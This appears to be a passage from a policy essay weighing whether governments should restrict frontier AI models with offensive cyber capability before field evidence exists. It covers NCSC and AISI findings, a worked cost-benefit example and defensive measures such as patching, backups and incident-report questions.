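Haigh's advice is mostly to remove easy openings for attackers. Organisations should take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and keep track of what remains and who owns it. They should replace or disconnect exposed systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in. They should also use passkeys where possible, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new but said it had become more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

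This seems like a reasonable use of incomplete evidence. The post doesn't claim that AI can beat a competent security team, and the advice would still be good if AI never could.

### Should governments act before there is proof?

The disagreement is stronger when the proposal is to restrict a model, because a restriction also harms people who would have used the model well.

One reason to act on test results is that proof from the field arrives only after somebody has been harmed. Because so little reaches the public, it might arrive much later or never. After the incidents in July, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough. Restrictions can also be reversed, unlike the release of an open-weight model. Recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. AISI, for example, wrongly expected Zero Energy to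 remain unsolved through 2026.

Field evidence about a restricted model is also hard to get, because few attackers can use the model, whether or not it is dangerous. A lack of observed attacks may mean that the restriction is working, so it is a mistake to cite the lack of attacks as a reason to lift the restriction.

People who want operational evidence first can point out that the tests leave out much of what stops real attackers, especially a security team. The Zero Energy network was also entirely on-premises, which AISI calls unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security.

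"Cannot rule out" is also a very low threshold for restricting a model. As models improve, testers will be able to rule out less, so a policy that uses this threshold would restrict every strong model from now on. Its supporters need to say what test result would persuade them to loosen the restrictions.

Restrictions also keep tools from defenders. Paul Chichester of the NCSC said government teams were using AI to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. Attackers often have alternatives. ARTEX campaigns, for example, ran mostly on cheap Chinese models. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published a commentary arguing that Mythos Preview was the start of a class of abilities that would spread, not a single model that could be contained.

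The second case is weaker if it means waiting for a disaster, but a government could get most of the missing evidence without a victim by commissioning a trial against human defenders on a copy of a real network. The two sides would then disagree only about what to do in the months before the results. If a developer is about to release a model as open weights, the case for delaying the release until the results are in is strong.

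For closed models, the main question is how much restricting them achieves. If open-weight models are four to six months behind, as Haigh said, a restriction gives defenders about that much extra time. That helps a software company that can fix its own flaws in weeks much more than it helps hospitals, which take well over a year on average to patch a flaw.

### What each mistake would cost

Suppose, as an invented example, that restricting a model for six months would cost defenders $500 million because they would find and fix flaws more slowly, and that releasing the model would lead to $2.5 billion of damage if attackers can already use such models to automate entire attacks. (Expert Insights cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy about that much.) If the restriction would prevent all of the damage, it is worthwhile when the probability that attackers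 can already do this is above 20%.

After a period with no public reports of end-to-end AI attacks, someone who started from even odds that they were happening would put the probability at 44% if such attacks rarely become public and at 9% if they nearly always do. A 44% probability favours restricting the model, while 9% favours releasing it. The decision therefore depends on how often investigators would recognise and publish such attacks, which nobody has measured.

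Whether the restriction is justified also depends on what attackers could use instead. If they could do three-quarters of the damage with other models, the restriction would prevent only $625 million of it. The probability would then have to exceed 80% to justify the restriction, and neither figure does. A government that studies only how dangerous a model is could easily make the wrong decision about restricting it.

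The same numbers give an estimate of what better evidence would be worth. With a 44% chance that such attacks are possible, the best choice without more information is to restrict the model, which costs $500 million. If a perfect trial could show beforehand whether the attacks were possible, the government would need the restriction only 44% of the time, at an average cost of $222 million, so the trial would be worth up to $278 million. A real trial would be imperfect, but even a tenth of that value would justify spending $28 million if the results came in time to affect the decision.

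The harm from restricting too little is also easier to trace than the harm from restricting too much. If a released model causes a major attack, people will investigate and blame whoever allowed the release. If a restriction leaves a small charity with a security flaw that AI would have found, nobody is likely to connect the resulting break-in with the restriction. Officials therefore have a personal reason to restrict too much, while developers have a reason to restrict too little, because restrictions reduce their sales. Neither group's instincts are a good substitute for measuring both kinds of harm.

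An overly strict rule may also outlast the evidence that justified it, because it can create jobs, procedures and companies that depend on it. An expiry date would help, with renewal depending on results the government specified in advance.

### Measures that help either way

The case for better basic security is the strongest, because it works against human attackers as well as AI. Among the large organisations in the NCSC's findings, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or abuse of a remote service. TechRadar reports that in August 2026 a campaign hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in print-server software, four days after the flaws were disclosed. The attacker probably used AI to build and test the attack, but installing a fix within those four days would have protected an organisation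 whether or not AI was involved.

Even measures that are useful either way have drawbacks. Installing updates within hours sometimes breaks things, and replacing old systems is expensive. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said organisations had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. If organisations ignored this advice before, repeating it more urgently may not achieve much without money or legal duties. The UK government has announced £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, which could help organisations that can't do this themselves.

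Preparing for break-ins also makes sense whatever AI can do. New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to assume that an attacker will compromise them. That means monitoring the network, separating its important parts and checking that backups work. If AI agents are as noisy on real networks as they are in tests, monitoring will be even more valuable.

Defensive AI is a harder case, since a wrong action can shut down a business. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for rating the risk of each defensive action, so that organisations can automate the safest ones first. The safest actions often involve advising a person instead of changing a system. The NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that proving a supposedly low-risk action is low risk still takes research.

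Giving vetted defenders early access to strong models is a compromise between releasing the models and restricting them. It lets defenders fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. But large companies can pass the vetting more easily and have the staff to use the results, while the neglected networks that AI agents attack most successfully tend to belong to organisations without these advantages. Early access therefore helps those organisations mainly if someone else, such as a software supplier or a public body, uses the model on their behalf.

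The easiest improvement might be to add four questions to a standard incident report form: which stages the AI carried out, what people did during the attack, which defences it met, and how many attempts failed. Victims could send their answers in confidence to a public body, which would combine them with AI companies' records and publish totals without names. Many answers would be "unknown", and the most careful attackers would still escape notice. Victims would also need some protection from lawsuits and fines, or few would answer honestly.

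If a system like this raised the chance of recognising and publishing an autonomous attack from 20% to even 60%, the absence of any published case would lower a 50% estimate that one had happened to 29%, rather than 44%. The system would also show how often attacks by AI fail, which no law or company now requires anyone to report.
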